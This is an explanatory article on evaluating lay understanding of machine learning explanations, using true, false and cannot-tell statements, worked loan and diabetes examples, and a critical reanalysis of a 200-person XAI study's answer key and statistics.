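# Testing whether people understand a model's explanation with true, false and cannot-tell statements

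## Explanations of models and the test of whether people understand them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that studies how to show people how machine learning models reach their predictions. In this field, an explanation is a chart, sentence, diagram or formula, along with any caption or note, that conveys something about a model or one of its predictions. Loan applicants, patients, doctors and auditors may all receive explanations, often with no training in machine learning. To find out whether such people understand an explanation, some researchers show it to them and ask them to mark statements about the model as true, false or impossible to tell from the explanation. The "cannot tell" option tests whether people notice what an explanation leaves out.

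In Europe, whether people understand an explanation matters legally. A mobile phone operator in Austria turned away a customer after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the explanation owed to the customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. An explanation that the customer misreads would do little to help them do either.

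### One loan model, explained six ways

Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, use a formula with two inputs, f(x) = 0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂, as a specimen of a very simple model. Suppose that a bank scores loan applications this way, with yearly income as x₁ and debt as x₂, both in tens of thousands of euros, and that it adds a small bonus for each year the applicant has been a customer:

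score = 0.7 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.1 × years

The bank lends to applicants who score 2 or more. An applicant who earns €40,000, owes €60,000 and joined three years ago scores 2.8 − 1.8 + 0.3 = 1.3, so gets no loan.

The simplest explanation is the model itself, shown as an equation like this one or as a decision tree, a diagram of branching questions about the inputs that ends in a prediction. Anyone willing to do the arithmetic can work out the result for any applicant. The equation does not summarize how much each input mattered. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), which tested four kinds of explanation on 200 people, counts the combined impact of the inputs among the things a displayed model leaves unspecified. That is debatable for a formula this short, because a patient reader could calculate much of that impact. How far such calculation counts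 depends on the rule behind the answer key, the researcher's list of correct answers.

Unlike the equation, global feature importance summarizes how much each input matters to the model as a whole, using one bar per input. For models built on weighted sums, Xuan and colleagues took the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, and scaled the results to add up to 1. For the loan model, the bars are 0.64 for income, 0.27 for debt and 0.09 for years. Because the signs are gone, the bars don't show whether more debt helps or hurts. They also don't show what decided any single case.

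Local feature importance shows how much each input contributed to one prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and the individual's result among the inputs. If the bank's average applicant earns €50,000, owes €20,000 and has been a customer for five years, the average score is 3.4, and the refused applicant falls 2.1 short of it. Debt accounts for 1.2 of the gap, income for 0.7 and years for 0.2. So debt lowered this applicant's score the most, even though income tops the global chart. The local bars don't show how the score would respond to a change. The applicant may conclude that paying off debt would raise the score, and with this formula it would. With a model whose score moves up and down irregularly as debt changes, it might not, and the bars could look exactly the same.

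A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. For the applicant above, €10,000 more income would have brought the score to exactly 2. Paying off more than €23,000 of debt would also have worked. The smallest change therefore concerns income, although debt weighed more heavily in the refusal. A counterfactual identifies a change that is enough, but doesn't rank the factors behind the result. It is also one of several possible counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues observed that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one to know.

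Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, give a medical example of the same mismatch. A local importance chart shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, but the counterfactual, the smallest change that would lower the prediction, combines lower blood pressure with more exercise. A patient who sees only the chart may think that lowering cholesterol is enough, while one who sees only the counterfactual may think that blood pressure and exercise are the main causes of the prediction.

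People also act on counterfactuals, which requires further assumptions. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. Her bank refuses her a loan and suggests a balance of $14,000. She decides to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also succeed, and that the advice will still hold when her age and income have changed. She may also assume that the bank gives similar applicants similar advice. The counterfactual establishes none of this. Günther and colleagues show a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) whose boundary between approval and refusal is so irregular that all three assumptions fail.

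A decision surface is a map of that boundary. It puts two inputs on the axes, holds the others at the individual's own values and colours each region by the model's prediction. With years fixed at three, the border for the refused applicant is the line where 0.7 × income − 0.3 × debt equals 1.7, and a reader can see which side of it any combination of income and debt falls on. In the diabetes models that Xuan and colleagues used, the researchers picked the two inputs on the axes at random from those with any importance, though a reader may suppose they are there because they matter most.

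When only one input varies, the map becomes a line called the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced ICE curves because averages can hide differences between cases. It simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rises with one input for about half the cases and falls for the rest. The average curve was nearly flat, while the individual curves sloped clearly up or down. One person's ICE curve is therefore poor evidence about anybody else's. It also does not measure how much the input contributed to the current prediction. In the loan model, the curve for income rises more than twice as steeply as the curve for debt falls, yet debt lowered this applicant's prediction more than income did.

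### Understanding the model, understanding the explanation

An applicant could read every one of these charts correctly and still know little about the bank's model. Someone who has watched the model at work for a year may also predict its decisions well but misread a SHAP chart. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, distinguishes understanding of the model from understanding of the explanation. Most studies of understanding in the survey concern the model. Only eight of the 97 papers appear under understanding of the explanation itself, which the survey describes as a useful sanity check.

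The survey also separates tested understanding, where participants must get something right, from self-reported understanding, where they rate their own grasp. The two often disagree. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would label a series of line graphs, with highlighting meant to mark the parts that the AI relied on. For one group the highlighting was fully accurate; for the others it overlapped with the right region by 85%, 70% or 55%. People with fully accurate highlighting predicted 69% of the labels correctly. At 70% and 55% overlap the figures were 54% and 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet 40% and 37% of the participants in those two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with accurate highlighting. Averaged across the groups, no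 self-rating had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24.

That experiment tested people's understanding of the model, so it cannot directly show how well they judge whether they have understood an explanation. But it is a reason to distrust studies that rely only on participants saying whether an explanation was clear.

Tests also differ in the kind of understanding they measure. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", or knowing how to do something, and say that each can be shallow or deep. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the participants with accurate highlighting predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern behind the labels. Marking statements as true or false mostly tests comprehension, though some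 statements, such as those about what would happen if an input changed, come closer to testing prediction.

### What a quiz on displayed facts misses

An obvious way to test whether people understand a local importance chart is to ask which input has the longest bar. People tend to answer such questions well, but interviews by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, show that a good answer can conceal how much they don't understand. The nine participants, who had no machine learning training, were told about an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit and had received a score of 31. Each participant saw a local importance chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. They answered the same four questions about each, using only the explanation in front of them, although no single explanation could answer all four: which three inputs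 had the biggest impact, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what would happen if that input went up, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50.

The participants generally understood what the explanations displayed. All nine correctly read the numbers on the local importance chart as a ranking. Four then used the sign and size of a bar to work out which way the input should move, and three derived advice for Alex from it. With the counterfactual, all nine understood that the listed changes had to happen together, and seven also concluded that the listed inputs were the most important ones. The ICE curves misled all nine into ranking the inputs by the slope or shape of their curves.

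These people would have scored well on a quiz that asked only about displayed facts, such as which bar is longest, because their mistakes were in what they added to those facts. The interviews also have a weakness besides the small number of participants. The question "Which three features had the biggest impact" implies that an answer exists, and a polite participant may feel obliged to give one. The results are good evidence that people can produce a plausible inference on request and seldom object that the explanation does not support it, but weaker evidence of how often people make such inferences unprompted. A written test can reduce the pressure to answer by including "cannot tell" among the options.

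Unsupported inferences matter in practice because it is hard to warn people against all of them. Günther and colleagues want providers to attach an "explanation card" that states which conclusions hold and which do not, so that the burden of working this out no longer falls on the applicant. Xuan and colleagues object that any explanation omits so much that a full list of its limits would overwhelm the reader. They propose pairing it with a complementary explanation that fills the most likely gap. Both remedies depend on knowing which unsupported inferences people actually make. A test can measure this by including undeterminable statements, which the explanation neither establishes nor rules out, alongside supported statements, whose truth or falsity follows from the explanation.

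### The 2023 proposal

The format goes back to *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, a position paper that Edward Small, Yueqing Xuan, Danula Hettiachchi and Kacper Sokol, then all at RMIT University in Australia, wrote for a 2023 workshop on human-centred XAI. It contains a plan for a study and no results. Small and colleagues wanted to measure comprehension, confidence and contentment, the last being a participant's view of how reliable and informative an explanation is. They defined comprehension as the gap between the information an explanation offers and the information a person takes from it, and divided it into four cells:

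| | The person grasps this | The person does not grasp this |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation offers | Known knowns | Unknown knowns |
| What the explanation lacks | Known unknowns | Unknown unknowns |

The counterfactual about €10,000 more income illustrates all four cases. An applicant who understands from it that an income of €50,000 would have secured the loan has a known known, and one who cannot make sense of it has an unknown known. An applicant who realises that it does not rank income against debt has a known unknown. One who is convinced by it that income was the main reason for the refusal has an unknown unknown, and will probably feel well informed. A quiz on displayed facts covers only the top row of the table.

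In the proposal's sample question, a loan application was rejected "because of your income (€42,000)". Participants read the statement "Income was the strongest factor in this specific loan application", choose between "True", "False", "Can't say" and "Don't know", and then rate their confidence. Another statement is that increasing the monthly repayment to €400 would change the decision.

A participant who answers "Can't say" is judging that the explanation does not settle whether the statement is true, and that judgement can be right or wrong. "Don't know" means only that the participant is unsure. The later study with 200 people did not offer "Don't know", so unsure participants had to pick one of the other answers.

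For the statement about repayments, "Can't say" is correct, since the explanation does not mention them. The statement about the strongest factor is harder to judge. Strictly, the answer should again be "Can't say", since "because of your income" gives a reason without comparing it to others. But many people would take those words to mean the main reason, and they could defend "True". A poor result on this question might reflect its wording more than a failure to see the limits of the explanation.

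Small and colleagues planned to use only models simple enough to explain with complete accuracy. Explanations of complicated models are often approximations, so a participant may understand the explanation correctly and still hold a false belief about the model. Background knowledge can also affect answers. People have opinions about what banks look for, and may mark a statement true because it is true of banks in general. Small and colleagues considered invented settings, including medical treatment for extraterrestrials, in which participants could rely only on the explanation. However, they leaned towards realistic settings, arguing that people engage more with decisions that could affect them.

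The 200-person study settled on chronic disease. Its models estimated a person's risk from seven measurements, among them blood glucose and body mass index (BMI), a ratio of weight to height. One of its items, slightly reworded, runs as follows:

- Explanation: "With a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 29, you would have been predicted low risk."
- Note: This is the smallest change to the person's BMI and glucose that gives the opposite prediction.
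- Statement: "BMI and glucose are the most influential of the seven factors in this person's result."
- Possible answers: true; false; cannot infer from the explanation.
- Correct answer: cannot infer from the explanation. The counterfactual identifies a change in two measurements that would have been enough to alter the prediction, and gives no information about how much any of the seven contributed to it.

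## When a statement counts as true, false or undeterminable

Researchers need a rule for deciding which statements are true, false or undeterminable before they can mark answers. In their 200-person study, Xuan and colleagues described undeterminable statements both as concerning information that the explanation "is not designed to communicate" and as requiring information that the explanation does not contain. For most charts, the two descriptions cover the same statements. They differ when the explanation is the whole model, as with the loan formula, because a reader can use the formula to calculate impacts that it does not display.

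### The compatible-models rule

A more precise rule, formulated here and not taken from any of the studies, starts from all the models that the explanation could be about. A model is compatible with an explanation if the explanation, including its caption and notes, would be correct for that model. Then:

- a statement is true if it holds in every compatible model;
- it is false if it holds in no compatible model;
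- it is undeterminable if it holds in some compatible models and fails in others.

Consider a chart that shows the size of each weight in a risk score but not its sign. These two models produce the same chart, with bars of 0.6 and 0.4:

f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

g(x) = −0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

"Raising the first input raises the risk" is undeterminable because it is true for f and false for g. "Raising the first input changes the risk" is true because every weighted sum with these bars gives the first input a nonzero weight. "The first input has no effect" is false for the same reason. Two compatible models that disagree are enough to prove a statement undeterminable, but proving it true or false requires an argument that covers every compatible model.

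Adding information to an explanation can only shrink the set of compatible models. If a caption adds that both inputs raise the risk, g is no longer compatible and the undeterminable statement becomes true. A small change to the caption can therefore make the answer key wrong, so each key applies only to the exact wording of one explanation.

Whether a statement can be determined also depends on what participants already know about the model. Everyone in the 200-person study saw four explanations in turn. Xuan and colleagues reused their trained models, but told participants that each explanation came from a differently configured model for a different disease. If participants had thought all four explanations described one model, those who saw the complete model first could have used it to settle statements about a later chart.

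Natural language inference, a task in language technology, uses a similar three-way division. Researchers label a pair of sentences "entailment" if the first makes the second true, "contradiction" if the first makes the second false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, "A woman is playing the cello" entails "Someone is playing an instrument", contradicts "Nobody is playing an instrument", and is neutral toward "The woman plays for a living". Labelers usually use some everyday knowledge and choose the label that fits what an ordinary reader would conclude. The compatible-models rule is stricter, since a single strange but possible model can make a statement undeterminable.

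### The published answer key

Xuan and colleagues published every statement from their study with its correct answer. These are the twelve for the decision tree, in shortened form:

| Explanation | Key: true | Key: false | Key: cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global feature importance | The model uses only three inputs, and insulin does not affect its predictions | Insulin influences the prediction for this person and everyone else | Raising BMI and age will raise the predicted risk |
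| Decision surface for glucose and BMI | Raising glucose to 135 and BMI to 36 will change the result to high risk | Raising glucose to 135 alone will change the result to high risk | BMI and glucose are the most influential of the seven factors in this result |
| Counterfactual: glucose of 150 and BMI of 29 would have given low risk | With glucose at 160 and BMI at 35, the result would not have changed | With BMI at 29 and glucose as it was, the result would have changed to low risk | BMI and glucose are the most influential of the seven factors in this result |
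| The whole decision tree | Raising blood pressure to 130 will change the result to high risk | Raising BMI to 38 will change the result to high risk | Blood pressure has the most impact on this person's result |

The decision surface gives the strongest basis for classifying statements as true or false. It shows the model's prediction for every plotted combination of glucose and BMI, and readers learn from its description that the other inputs stay fixed. All models compatible with it therefore make the same prediction for a glucose of 135 and a BMI of 36, although a reader may struggle to place a point very close to a border.

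The surface does not establish which factors are most influential. Suppose the person is 30 years old. One model uses only glucose and BMI. Another makes the same predictions for 30-year-olds but predicts high risk for everybody over 31. Both produce the same surface, but age has no effect in the first model and could change this person's result within two years in the second.

### What the importance chart supports

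For the tree's importance chart, Xuan and colleagues measured how much each input's splits reduced Gini impurity in the training data, the past cases the model learned from. Gini impurity describes how mixed a group is. With two outcomes, it is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when half the group has each outcome. The measure doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers risk, so the argument about the two weights applies here too. If someone swapped "high risk" and "low risk" throughout the training data and the tree, every bar would stay the same length, but BMI and age would have the opposite effect.

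A participant who knows that the model is a decision tree could defend answering "false" to the statement about raising BMI and age, even though it seems undeterminable. A tree changes its prediction only when an input crosses a threshold, so an increase in BMI from 24 to 25 will often change nothing, and a person already at high risk cannot move any higher. If the statement is about every increase for every person, it is false for all decision trees. It is undeterminable only if it is about the general direction of the effect. A safer version would be "For at least one person, a higher BMI would change the prediction from low risk to high risk".

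The statements about insulin show why researchers need to decide the correct answer to each statement separately. A global chart usually doesn't show whether a statement about an individual case is true or false. But the false statement about insulin concerns one person as well as everyone else, and the chart shows that it is false if a missing bar means that the model never uses insulin.

Strictly, a bar of zero does not prove that the model ignores an input. Suppose a model predicts high risk when exactly one of insulin and age is above its limit, and the training data has equal numbers of cases in all four combinations. If the tree splits on insulin first, both resulting groups are still half high-risk, so impurity stays at 0.5 and insulin's importance is zero. The splits on age then separate the cases perfectly and receive all the importance. Yet moving anyone's insulin across the limit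 would reverse their prediction. Real data almost never balance this exactly, so it would be unreasonable to mark participants wrong for taking a missing bar to mean that the input is ignored. A caption stating that the model ignores inputs without a bar would remove the doubt.

### How the counterfactual depends on its note

The counterfactual sentence describes only one alternative, a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 29. Suppose the person has a glucose of 170 and a BMI of 38. All three models below predict high risk for this person and low risk for the alternative, but their predictions differ for the situations in the two supported statements.

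| The model predicts high risk when | Prediction at glucose 160, BMI 35 | Prediction at glucose 170, BMI 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose is above 165 | Low | High |
| BMI is above 30 | High | Low |
| Glucose is above 150 or BMI is above 29 | High | High |

The published key is correct only if both predictions are high. Both statements would therefore be undeterminable from the counterfactual sentence alone, but Xuan and colleagues' note that the change was the "SMALLEST possible" supports them. The note rules out the glucose-only model, in which lowering glucose to 165 would have been enough, and the BMI-only model, in which lowering BMI to 30 would have been enough, so only the model that uses both measurements remains.

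Even with the note, whether the "true" statement is correct depends on the person's original values, so anyone checking the key needs to look at those first. A glucose of 160 is closer than 150 to the person's original value only if that value is above 155, and a BMI of 35 is closer than 29 only if the original BMI is above 32. When both conditions hold, moving to 160 and 35 is a smaller change on each measurement than the counterfactual, so it cannot reverse the result. But if the person's glucose were 152, moving to 160 would be a larger change than moving to 150, and whether the combined change was smaller would depend on how the researchers weighed glucose against BMI.

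The "false" statement is easier to defend because lowering BMI to 29 alone is a smaller change than the full counterfactual change for anyone whose glucose was not already 150.

The note itself is also open to some doubt. Xuan and colleagues generated the counterfactuals with a method called FACE and describe the results as "realistic, feasible and actionable". A method that looks for feasible changes may skip a smaller change that is less realistic. In their later paper on complementary explanations, they instead use the phrase "smallest actionable feature change". By that description, there could be a smaller change to something a patient cannot alter, such as age. The description would still support the published key if every smaller change to glucose and BMI also counted as actionable, but feasibility alone would not support it.

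If the note is wrong, a participant who trusts it can be marked correct for answering "true" and end up with a false belief about the model. The researchers can rule this out for the two supported statements by running the tree on the altered values. To verify the whole note, they would have to check that no smaller change reverses the result.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues call explanations "leaky" when reading them correctly depends on hidden details of how the explanation method works. For counterfactuals, those details include which inputs the method treats as changeable. A fair answer key cannot rely on details that participants never received. For example, if nobody tells participants that a counterfactual shows the smallest change that would alter the model's output, the compatible models must include some in which a smaller change would alter it.

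### Missing information and undefined terms

When the explanation is the whole tree, only one model is compatible with it. A reader can check either supported statement by following the branches for a blood pressure of 130 or a BMI of 38. Every clearly defined statement about the tree's predictions can therefore be shown to be true or false, however long it takes to check. Yet the published answer key gives "cannot tell" as the correct answer to the statement that blood pressure has the most impact on one person's result.

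Whether that answer is right depends on what "impact" means. For example, a small tree might predict high risk if glucose is above 140. For everyone else, it predicts high risk if blood pressure is above 120 and low risk otherwise. A person with a glucose of 135 and a blood pressure of 80 gets a low-risk prediction.

Suppose an input has more impact if a smaller change in it reverses the result. To reverse the result, glucose has to rise by just over 5 units or blood pressure by just over 40. Once the two measurements are put on a common scale, we can tell from the tree which has more impact.

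Now suppose impact means a share of the gap in predicted risk between this person and the average patient, as in SHAP. The answer then depends on the other patients. If half of them have a glucose above 140, a tenth have a blood pressure above 120 and the two are unrelated, the model predicts high risk for 55% of patients. Glucose accounts for 47.5 points of the 55-point gap, and blood pressure for 7.5. Swapping the two proportions would swap these shares, even though the tree and the person stay the same. Under this definition, "cannot tell" is correct because information about the other patients is missing.

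Xuan and colleagues justify their answer key on the grounds that importance in a tree comes from the impurity criterion, not the tree's structure. That is a good reason if "impact" means the measure behind their importance charts, which can't be calculated without knowing how many training cases of each kind went down each branch. But that measure describes the whole model, while the statement is about one person's result. The statement explains "impact" only as being "most important", so a lay reader can't tell which measure to use. Some participants also saw it alongside the true statement that raising blood pressure to 130 would change the result, which gave them a fair reason to think that blood pressure mattered most.

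A reader may be unable to judge a statement because information is missing or because a term is undefined. If information is missing, the reader could judge the statement after learning every fact about the model, its training data and the person, but if a term is undefined, the reader would still have to ask what it means. A participant who answers "cannot tell" because "impact" is vague has noticed a problem with the statement, but may not have noticed the limits of the explanation.

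The statement about the most influential factors has the same weakness when it accompanies the counterfactual. A note that the change is the smallest possible makes the statement true if "most influential" means the inputs that most easily reverse the result when changed, but the statement is undeterminable if the phrase means the inputs that contributed most to the result.

A statement can also leave out something the reader needs. Some participants in the 200-person study saw a logistic regression model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, with all its weights shown. One statement was that increasing a person's blood pressure and BMI would decrease their predicted risk, and the published answer is "cannot tell". Another statement, for which the published answer is "true", was that decreasing glucose and BMI decreases the risk. If that holds for decreases of any size, BMI must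 have a positive weight. If blood pressure also had a positive weight, the first statement would be false. "Cannot tell" is defensible only if blood pressure has a negative weight, because the two increases then work against each other and the result depends on their sizes, which the statement doesn't give.

For example, with weights of −0.01 for blood pressure and 0.09 for BMI, raising blood pressure by 20 and BMI by 1 lowers the weighted sum by 0.11, while raising both by 5 increases it by 0.40. The participant knows everything about the model except the size of the changes, which the statement should have given. A participant who takes the statement to cover all increases could correctly answer "false".

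When a model is fully displayed, an undeterminable statement about it has to concern something outside the display. For example, people who see only a tree diagram can't tell whether "The model is right for more than 80% of patients" is true. The statement is false for the tree in the study, which had an accuracy of 77%, but the branches don't show this. It is unclear whether such a statement would tempt anyone to read too much into the diagram.

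### Medical knowledge and two-part statements

Many people know that diabetes becomes more common with age and weight. Xuan and colleagues asked participants to answer based on their understanding of the explanation, but a participant may reasonably think that any sensible diabetes model treats a high BMI as a risk. Such a participant in effect rules out models that fit the explanation but seem medically absurd, so the statement about raising BMI and age looks true.

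Discarding models in this way is risky, because a model trained on real patients can contradict medical knowledge. If the "cannot tell" answer for blood pressure and BMI is right, the logistic regression model lowers the predicted risk as blood pressure rises, although doctors associate high blood pressure with diabetes. A participant who relied on medical knowledge would have misjudged this effect.

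Participants can also use medical knowledge to answer correctly without understanding the explanation. The true statement that lower glucose and BMI mean a lower predicted risk agrees with common health advice, so a participant could mark it correctly without looking at the formula. Researchers can reduce both problems by warning participants that the model may contradict medical knowledge, and by including some statements that are unexpected but supported by the explanation.

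A statement that joins two claims with "and", such as "The model uses only three inputs, and insulin does not affect its predictions", is true only if both claims are true. If either is false, the whole statement is false, so a participant may correctly reject it after understanding only one of them. If one is true and the other undeterminable, the whole statement is undeterminable, and an answer of "true" doesn't show which claim the participant considered.

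The word "and" can make a single claim ambiguous. "Raising BMI and age will raise the predicted risk" may mean that each increase raises the risk by itself, or that the two together do. If BMI raised the risk strongly and age lowered it slightly, the first reading would be false, but the second could be true for many people. Splitting the statement in two and naming the size of each change would remove the ambiguity.

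### Checking a key before the study

For each undeterminable statement, researchers can write down two models compatible with the explanation, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false. If they cannot find such a pair, the explanation may determine whether the statement is true, or a term in the statement may need a definition. For each supported statement, a colleague can try to build a compatible model that contradicts the answer key. With small decision trees, a program can automate much of this by generating thousands of trees, keeping those that match the explanation and evaluating the statement in each. The search should include models that participants have no reason to exclude, even if the researchers know the real model is different.

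Experts should also judge independently whether each statement is true, false or undeterminable, seeing exactly what participants will see and not the intended answers. Xuan and colleagues relied on one XAI expert and on pilot studies to vet their undeterminable statements. They ran two pilot rounds with 12 researchers from their own centre and two with a total of 15 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. The pilots helped to refine the wording and difficulty of the questions, but they are a weak test of the answer key, because participants who disagree with it may have misread the explanation, or the key may be wrong. Several experts working separately can help to distinguish these cases, and any statement they disagree on should be reworded or dropped.

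Simple models, which Small and colleagues favoured for the accuracy of their explanations, also make an answer key easier to verify. A decision tree with three inputs divides all possible patients into a few groups, and a researcher can check a general statement against every group. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues used a three-layer neural network with six inputs. Researchers can still compute what such a network predicts after a specific change to one person's data, but it is much harder to verify a general claim, such as that raising an input always improves the score.

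## The 200-person experiment on four kinds of explanation

The 200-person study put the 2023 proposal into practice. Xuan and colleagues published their full account in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 2025, and concluded that the explanations people understand best are also more likely to mislead them. Their data show convincingly that most participants missed the limits of all four kinds of explanation, but the evidence that they did so more often with the easier explanations is much weaker.

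### Participants and procedure

The participants were paid online crowd workers in the United Kingdom. Of the 201 who finished, one failed an attention check, which left 200. About 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms, and 69.5% had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but 64% had at least a bachelor's degree. They averaged 2.46 correct answers on a four-question test of reading graphs, close to the US average of 2.2.

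Each participant worked with either logistic regression or a decision tree and saw all four kinds of explanation in random order: a global importance chart, a decision surface, a counterfactual, and the model itself, displayed as a formula or a tree. The experiment therefore compares explanations using answers from the same people, but compares the two kinds of model using answers from different people.

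For each explanation, participants read what the model was for and saw an anonymous patient's measurements and predicted risk. They then saw the explanation with a short description of how to read it. On the same page, they judged one supported and one undeterminable statement, in random order, and rated their confidence in each answer. They were randomly given either a true or a false version of the supported statement. After rating the explanation, they moved on and could not go back. Each participant judged eight statements, and the correct answer to four of them was "cannot tell".

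Each explanation had its own patient and disease (diabetes, heart disease, kidney disease or bowel disease), which seems to have stopped participants from using one explanation to judge the next. Scores did not rise between the first explanation and the fourth, and participants who happened to see the whole model first did not consistently do better afterwards.

All the statements were about the model's inputs, either how much they mattered or what would happen if they changed. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this narrows the scope of their results. People may be better or worse at noticing that an explanation omits other things, such as how often the model is wrong or whose data it learned from.

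### Why the models were simple

Logistic regression and small decision trees are transparent models, meaning a person can inspect the whole calculation. Xuan and colleagues chose them for the same reason as in the 2023 proposal. An explanation can match such a model exactly, so an inaccurate explanation can't be the cause of a participant's false belief. They point to earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately built fair-looking approximations to explain unfair models. A person could understand such an approximation perfectly and still be mistaken about the model.

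Using transparent models also allowed the model itself to be one of the four explanations, which would be pointless with a large neural network. However, the results may not apply to complicated models. People might be more cautious about a chart if they knew it only approximated the system behind it, or they might not notice the difference.

### How many people answered correctly

Supported accuracy is the share of supported statements that people answered correctly, and limit recognition is the share of undeterminable statements that they answered "cannot tell". Supported accuracy was 0.85 for the decision surface, 0.68 for the importance chart, 0.53 for the counterfactual and 0.50 for the displayed model.

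For limit recognition, Xuan and colleagues give a figure in the text only for counterfactuals, 0.39, and show the others as bars. The others follow from their regression, which gives each explanation's difference in log odds from the displayed model, where odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Counterfactuals had 77 correct answers and 123 wrong ones, so their odds were 0.63. Their coefficient is 0.53, so dividing 0.63 by e^0.53, or about 1.7, gives the displayed model's odds. These are about 0.37, which means a limit recognition of 0.27. The coefficients for the decision surface (−0.16) and the importance chart (−0.39) give limit recognition of 0.24 and 0.20.

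The paper's tests also show how the two answers were related. The counts below are reconstructed from its published statistics and could be off by one or so.

| Explanation | Supported statement right | Undeterminable statement right | Both right | Only supported right | Only undeterminable right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 170 (85%) | 48 (24%) | 39 | 131 | 9 | 21 |
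| Importance chart | 135 (68%) | 40 (20%) | 27 | 108 | 13 | 52 |
| Counterfactual | 105 (53%) | 77 (39%) | 35 | 70 | 42 | 53 |
| Displayed model | 100 (50%) | 54 (27%) | 19 | 81 | 35 | 65 |

For every explanation, people did better on the supported statement than on the undeterminable one. Xuan and colleagues checked these differences with McNemar's test, which compares two right-or-wrong results from the same people. It ignores everyone who got both right or both wrong, and asks whether the remaining people split unevenly. For the importance chart, 108 people got only the supported statement right and 13 got only the undeterminable one right, so the test statistic is:

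(108 − 13)² / (108 + 13) = 74.59

The statistic is significant at the usual 5% level if it is above 3.84. It was 106.31 for the decision surface, 18.24 for the displayed model and 7.0 for the counterfactual. When Xuan and colleagues tested the two kinds of model separately, every difference was significant except the one for counterfactuals about the decision tree, at 3.07.

These tests show that people got more of the supported statements right, but not that they understood them. Someone who never considered "cannot tell" and guessed at random between "true" and "false" would get about half the supported statements right and none of the undeterminable ones. Accuracy on supported statements was barely above half for the counterfactual and the displayed model, but it was 85% for the decision surface, so most participants must have been able to read the map.

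Xuan and colleagues found that supported accuracy was significantly higher for the decision surface and the importance chart than for the counterfactual and the displayed model. Limit recognition was significantly higher for the counterfactual than for each of the other three explanations.

### Do clearer explanations mislead more?

Xuan and colleagues concluded from these results that "highly comprehensible explanations are more susceptible to user misinterpretation". They group the decision surface and the importance chart as easy to understand but misleading, and the counterfactual and the displayed model as harder to understand but less misleading. They suggest, plausibly, that a person who finds a chart easy may trust it, feel that they know how the model works, and stop asking what the chart leaves out.

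Limit recognition averages 22% for the two easier explanations and 33% for the two harder ones, but the counterfactual accounts for most of that gap. Without it, the harder group has only the displayed model, at 27%.

The regression also doesn't show a reliable difference between the displayed model and either of the easier explanations. The coefficients are −0.39 for the importance chart (standard error 0.24) and −0.16 for the decision surface (standard error 0.23), and a coefficient normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. Converted into percentages, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 13 points below the displayed model to 2 points above it for the importance chart, and from 10 points below to 6 points above for the decision surface. The importance chart may well be more misleading than the displayed model, but 200 people were too few to tell.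 The paper's paired tests of limit recognition don't address this question, because they compare only the counterfactual with the other explanations.

Among participants who saw explanations of a decision tree, only about 21% recognised what was missing, whether they saw the decision surface map or the full tree (the coefficient for the decision surface was 0.00). Yet about 85% answered the supported statement correctly with the map, compared with about half with the tree. If ease of understanding made people overlook an explanation's limits, clearly fewer people should have recognised what was missing with the map than with the tree.

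The results for the counterfactual and the displayed model also cast doubt on the claim that easier explanations mislead more. Supported accuracy was similar for the two, at 53% and 50%, and participants rated the counterfactual as much easier to understand. Limit recognition was about 12 points higher for the counterfactual (p = 0.02), but it should have been lower if the claim were true. This gap is roughly four times the one between the displayed model and the decision surface, the hardest and easiest of the four explanations. Something other than difficulty must have made people more cautious about counterfactuals. Perhaps a sentence about one hypothetical patient looks less complete than a chart, though the experiment did not test this.

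The best evidence for the claim comes from comparing the counterfactual with the decision surface. Both came with the same undeterminable statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors in the patient's result, so its wording cannot explain the difference in scores. For the counterfactual, 39% of people recognised that the explanation could not settle the statement, compared with only 24% for the decision surface. About 40 people answered correctly for the counterfactual alone, and 11 for the surface alone. The decision surface was the easier explanation and did worse, as Xuan and colleagues would predict. But the two explanations differ in many ways besides ease. A decision surface has BMI and glucose on its axes and shows the result changing as they vary, which may suggest that they control the prediction. A reader could get that impression without finding the picture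 especially easy.

Some of the caution about counterfactuals may also have been confusion. Of the 77 people who correctly chose "cannot tell" for the counterfactual's undeterminable statement, 42 got the supported statement wrong, compared with 9 of 48 for the decision surface. A confused person may choose "cannot tell" for every statement and so get the undeterminable one right by accident.

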